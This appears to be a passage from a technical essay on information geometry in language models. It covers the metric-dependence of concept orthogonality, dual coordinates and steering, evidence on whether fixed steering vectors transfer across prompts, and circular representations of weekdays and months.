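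There are exceptions, in which the same direction changes a concept with the least KL divergence at every hidden state. Take the vocabulary of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" again, and suppose that the unembedding vectors have only two coordinates, the first for gender and the second for language. The model then cannot express any association between gender and language. The two are independent in every prediction it can make, so $H$ is always diagonal and (1, 0) is always that direction for gender.

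### Keeping two concepts orthogonal

Real models can express such associations. Suppose each unembedding vector has a third coordinate, equal to 1 for "king" and "reine" and 0 for "queen" and "roi". Increasing this coordinate of the final representation makes the model associate male with English and female with French, and decreasing it does the reverse.

The gender direction is $u = (1, 0, 0)$ and the language direction is $v = (0, 1, 0)$. Their inner product, $u^\top H v$, is the covariance of gender and language under the current prediction. The table gives the cosine of the angle between them at three final representations, and the KL divergence in nats when the first two coordinates each increase by 0.1.

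| Context | $\lambda$ | "king" and "reine" | "queen" and "roi" | Cosine of directions | Cosine of probes | KL of joint step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (0, 0, 0) | 25% each | 25% each | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| English king, French queen | (0, 0, 2.2) | 45% each | 5% each | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.0045 |
| English queen, French king | (0, 0, −2.2) | 5% each | 45% each | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0005 |

The two directions are the same vectors in all three rows, but they are orthogonal under the metric only in the neutral context. Raising either coordinate alone by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.00125 nats in every row. Raising both by 0.1 gives the sum of the two separate divergences in the neutral context, and 80% more or 80% less than that sum in the other two.

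The probes that read the first two coordinates have the same entries as $u$ and $v$, but they are covectors, so their inner product uses $H^{-1}$. Here, their cosine has the opposite sign to that of $u$ and $v$ under $H$. A claim that two concepts are orthogonal is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the metric, the state, and whether it concerns displacements or probes.

Using a fixed inner product, such as the causal inner product, removes the metric's dependence on the hidden state. But for any two directions that are not multiples of each other, some fixed inner product makes them orthogonal, so the choice of inner product needs a justification beyond the orthogonality it produces.

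We can also test whether two concepts interfere by applying the probe for one to the shift for the other, which requires no metric. In the example, the language probe gives zero for the gender shift in every context, although that shift may still change the total probability of French words.

### Two flat coordinate systems on a curved space

The space of predictions is curved under the Fisher–Rao metric. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the square roots of the probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a unit sphere, because their squares add up to one. The Fisher–Rao distance is twice the angle between two such points, so the space is one eighth of a sphere of radius 2. Its corners are the three predictions that put all the probability on one token. The shortest paths between the corners form a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees instead of the 180 degrees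 in flat space.

A metric's matrix can vary even when the space has no curvature. In the four-word model without the third coordinate, the entries of $H$ change with the prediction, but the space is a flat square. Stretching each coordinate separately would make the metric constant, which no change of coordinates can do on a sphere.

Yet softmax predictions also have two flat coordinate systems, the final representation $\lambda$ and the dual coordinates $\phi$. "Flat" has a different meaning here and describes a connection, which is a rule for deciding whether arrows at different points are the same. In $\lambda$, two arrows are the same if they change all log-odds by the same amounts, and in $\phi$, if they change the expected unembedding vector by the same amount. Under either rule, an arrow carried around a closed loop returns unchanged.

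Neither rule preserves lengths or angles, so neither contradicts the curvature. Under a third rule, which preserves both, carrying an arrow around the triangle between the three corners turns it by 90 degrees because of the curvature.

The metric links the two flat systems in a simple way. Take a fixed displacement $\delta$ in $\lambda$, and a displacement that moves $\phi$ by a fixed $\beta$. To first order, the second displacement is $H^{-1}\beta$ in $\lambda$, so the inner product of the two is

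$$\delta^\top H\,(H^{-1}\beta) = \delta^\top\beta$$

$H$ cancels out, so a fixed shift has the same inner product with a fixed dual displacement at every state, even though both lengths vary. That inner product is also how much the shift changes the probe's reading.

Park and colleagues conclude from their interpolation experiments that a flat geometry cannot capture the semantic structure of the representation space. Their results rule out a constant metric, because if $H$ were constant, $\phi$ would be a linear function of $\lambda$, and mixing logits would trace the same path as mixing distributions. But a "fixed direction" can still be defined in two ways, as a direction that is constant in $\lambda$ coordinates or one that is constant in $\phi$ coordinates.

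The suitable meaning depends on the concept. The log-odds of one token against another is linear in $\lambda$. In the three-token model, the probability of the first token is linear in $\phi$, because it is the first dual coordinate. Neither quantity is linear in the other coordinate system. A fixed displacement in $\phi$ is also not always possible, because $\phi$ cannot leave the region that the unembedding vectors enclose.

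The two systems are not interchangeable for steering either. Park and colleagues consider a concept whose probability depends on a linear reading of $\phi$. The weights of that reading form a displacement in $\lambda$, so they can be added to the final representation without a type mismatch. Among changes that produce a given reading, this addition minimises the KL divergence from the steered prediction to the original one. But the concept's contribution to that divergence is weighted by the probability of the paired tokens after steering, so steering can lower the divergence by moving probability away from those tokens, which is an unwanted side effect. Dual steering avoids this because its divergence uses the tokens' probability before steering, which is fixed.

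### Earlier layers

The exact results no longer hold at earlier layers. A fixed displacement $v$ changes the final representation by $f(h+v) - f(h)$, which generally depends on $h$, and a straight line of hidden states becomes a curved path of final representations. At the final layer, a concept's covector $\beta$ is fixed and only the metric $H$ varies, but at an earlier layer the gradient of the same reading is $J^\top\beta$, so the covector varies with the state too.

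The last normalisation alone can reverse the effect of adding a fixed vector. An example is a two-coordinate model with RMS normalisation, all learned factors equal to one, and a probe on $\lambda$ with weights (1, 2). Adding (1, 0) after the normalisation raises the probe's reading by 1 at every state. The table shows what happens if we add it just before the normalisation.

| State before steering | State after steering | Reading before | Reading after |
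|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 2.53 |

In the second row, the added vector makes the state longer, so normalisation shrinks both coordinates. The second coordinate, which has the larger weight, loses more than the first gains.

Attention and the feed-forward networks add further nonlinearity. Whether one vector has a similar effect across contexts is therefore a question for experiments.

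### Evidence that fixed directions carry over

The most direct evidence comes from Picozzi's reusable updates, which on average moved new prompts in the intended direction in every setting. A single update for both truthfulness and reduced sycophancy also transferred to new prompts in all four models. However, the target change on the donor prompts was at most 0.2 nats of log-odds, and an average over eight new prompts can hide individual prompts that moved the wrong way.

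He used a Fisher metric to choose these vectors, but each was a fixed displacement once chosen. So a fixed vector can have a consistent effect even when the metric varies.

Wang and colleagues' FishBack comparisons test larger changes. CAA, which adds the same vector in every context, still did better than FishBack in about three cases out of ten. But in the worst quarter of cases, it caused at least 3.0 times as much off-target KL as FishBack in GPT-2 Small, 5.7 times in Llama-3-8B and 5.2 times in Qwen3-8B. So a fixed vector can be nearly optimal for one prompt but cause far more off-target KL than FishBack on another.

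Picozzi also tested whether relations between words, such as country to capital, gender and tense, shift Pythia-410M's predictions in a consistent direction. He calculated how the probabilities change from one side of a pair to the other, then compared these changes across pairs. The average cosine was 0.49, compared with 0.33 for a control with permuted geometry, so most of the alignment does not depend on the relation. The test also measures consistency in probabilities rather than log-odds. A relation that changed log-odds by a constant amount could score lower, because the same change in log-odds moves probabilities by different amounts.

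### Loops and reversals

Days and months behaved differently in the same analysis, with an average alignment of 0.00. No single displacement can represent "the next day", because seven steps lead back to the starting day. Seven times the displacement would then equal zero, so the displacement itself would have to be zero.

This argument applies to probabilities as well as hidden states. If each day has one typical prediction, the seven changes between successive days add up to zero in any model. The contrast with country-to-capital pairs therefore comes partly from comparing a loop with open pairs, which makes it weaker evidence about how the model represents either.

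Picozzi found that moving one day forward is close to a rotation that preserves distances. His measure of departure from such a rotation was 0.29 for cyclic concepts and 1.02 for relations. The fitted angle for weekdays was 0.902 radians, and an exact seventh of a turn is 0.898. However, his reference positions for the days were equally spaced by construction.

Wurgaft and colleagues credit Engels and colleagues (2024) with finding the weekday circle in hidden states, and report a matching circle in the model's predictions. The predictions form a circle because the model gives most of the probability to the right day and much of the rest to the days before and after it.

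A circle can still have fixed linear structure. The days can lie in a fixed plane, and one fixed matrix can rotate each day to the next. A fixed probe can also identify each day, since a straight line can separate any corner of a regular seven-sided polygon from the other six. But a circle rules out the narrower hypothesis that each concept has a single direction along which the model moves.

The months in Llama 3.1 8B do not closely match twelve evenly spaced points on a flat circle. Such points would give a correlation of 0.97 between straight-line distances and distances around the circle. Wurgaft and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.53 between the months' straight-line distances and their distances along the prediction curve. The months may be unevenly spaced, or their curve may not lie in a single plane.

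Audits of steering also provide evidence against fixed vectors. Wang et al. cite Tan et al. (2024) and Braun et al. (2025) as reporting that a steering vector's effect varies between inputs and sometimes reverses. The normalisation example shows that reversals can occur even when the concept has an exact linear probe. Reversals could also come from a vector estimated on too few examples or one that mixes the concept with something else.

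Adding steering vectors can fail too. When Picozzi steered an instruction-tuned model on sycophancy and style together, the sum of two CAA vectors moved sycophancy in the wrong direction. Solving once for a weighted sum of the two objectives let him control the balance between them. However, his version of CAA averages gradients over contrasting examples, whereas standard CAA averages differences between hidden states. Gradients are covectors, so adding them to a hidden state assumes a Euclidean metric. Standard CAA vectors might have combined better.

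### How each side can reply

One argument for fixed directions comes from the transformer architecture. Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, and later layers apply fixed matrices to the normalised stream. This favours storing information in consistent directions, whatever the KL divergence of moving along them. On this view, the pullback metric measures how strongly moving along a direction affects the model's output, and that effect can vary between contexts without changing what the direction represents. Concepts represented as loops are also compatible with this view, since the points on a loop can be combinations of a few fixed directions.

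The strongest objection to this defence is that the claim it protects is too weak to be useful for control. A fixed direction can exist in the residual stream while the effect of moving along it varies in size or even sign. The exact guarantee at the final layer holds for arbitrary lists of token pairs, so it cannot show that the model organises concepts linearly. And if researchers may combine as many fixed directions as they need, almost any curve counts as linear. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore want steering researchers to look for the right geometry instead of the right direction.

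The reply about control is convincing for large interventions at earlier layers, where a fixed vector has no guaranteed effect. It is not an argument against fixed probes or small shifts that researchers have tested across many prompts.

Two measurements on the same prompts would separate the disagreements. For a fixed vector $v$ and concept probe $\beta$, $\beta^\top Jv$ is the first-order change in the concept reading, and the squared length $v^\top Gv$ measures the change in the whole prediction. If the first number stayed nearly constant across prompts, the direction would have a stable local meaning. If only the second varied, a fixed direction with a strength chosen for each prompt could still control the concept consistently, though not always with the smallest possible change in the whole prediction. If the first number changed sign, no positive strength would make the vector work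 on every prompt. One Jacobian-vector product per prompt is enough to compute both numbers, so this test is feasible for models with billions of parameters.
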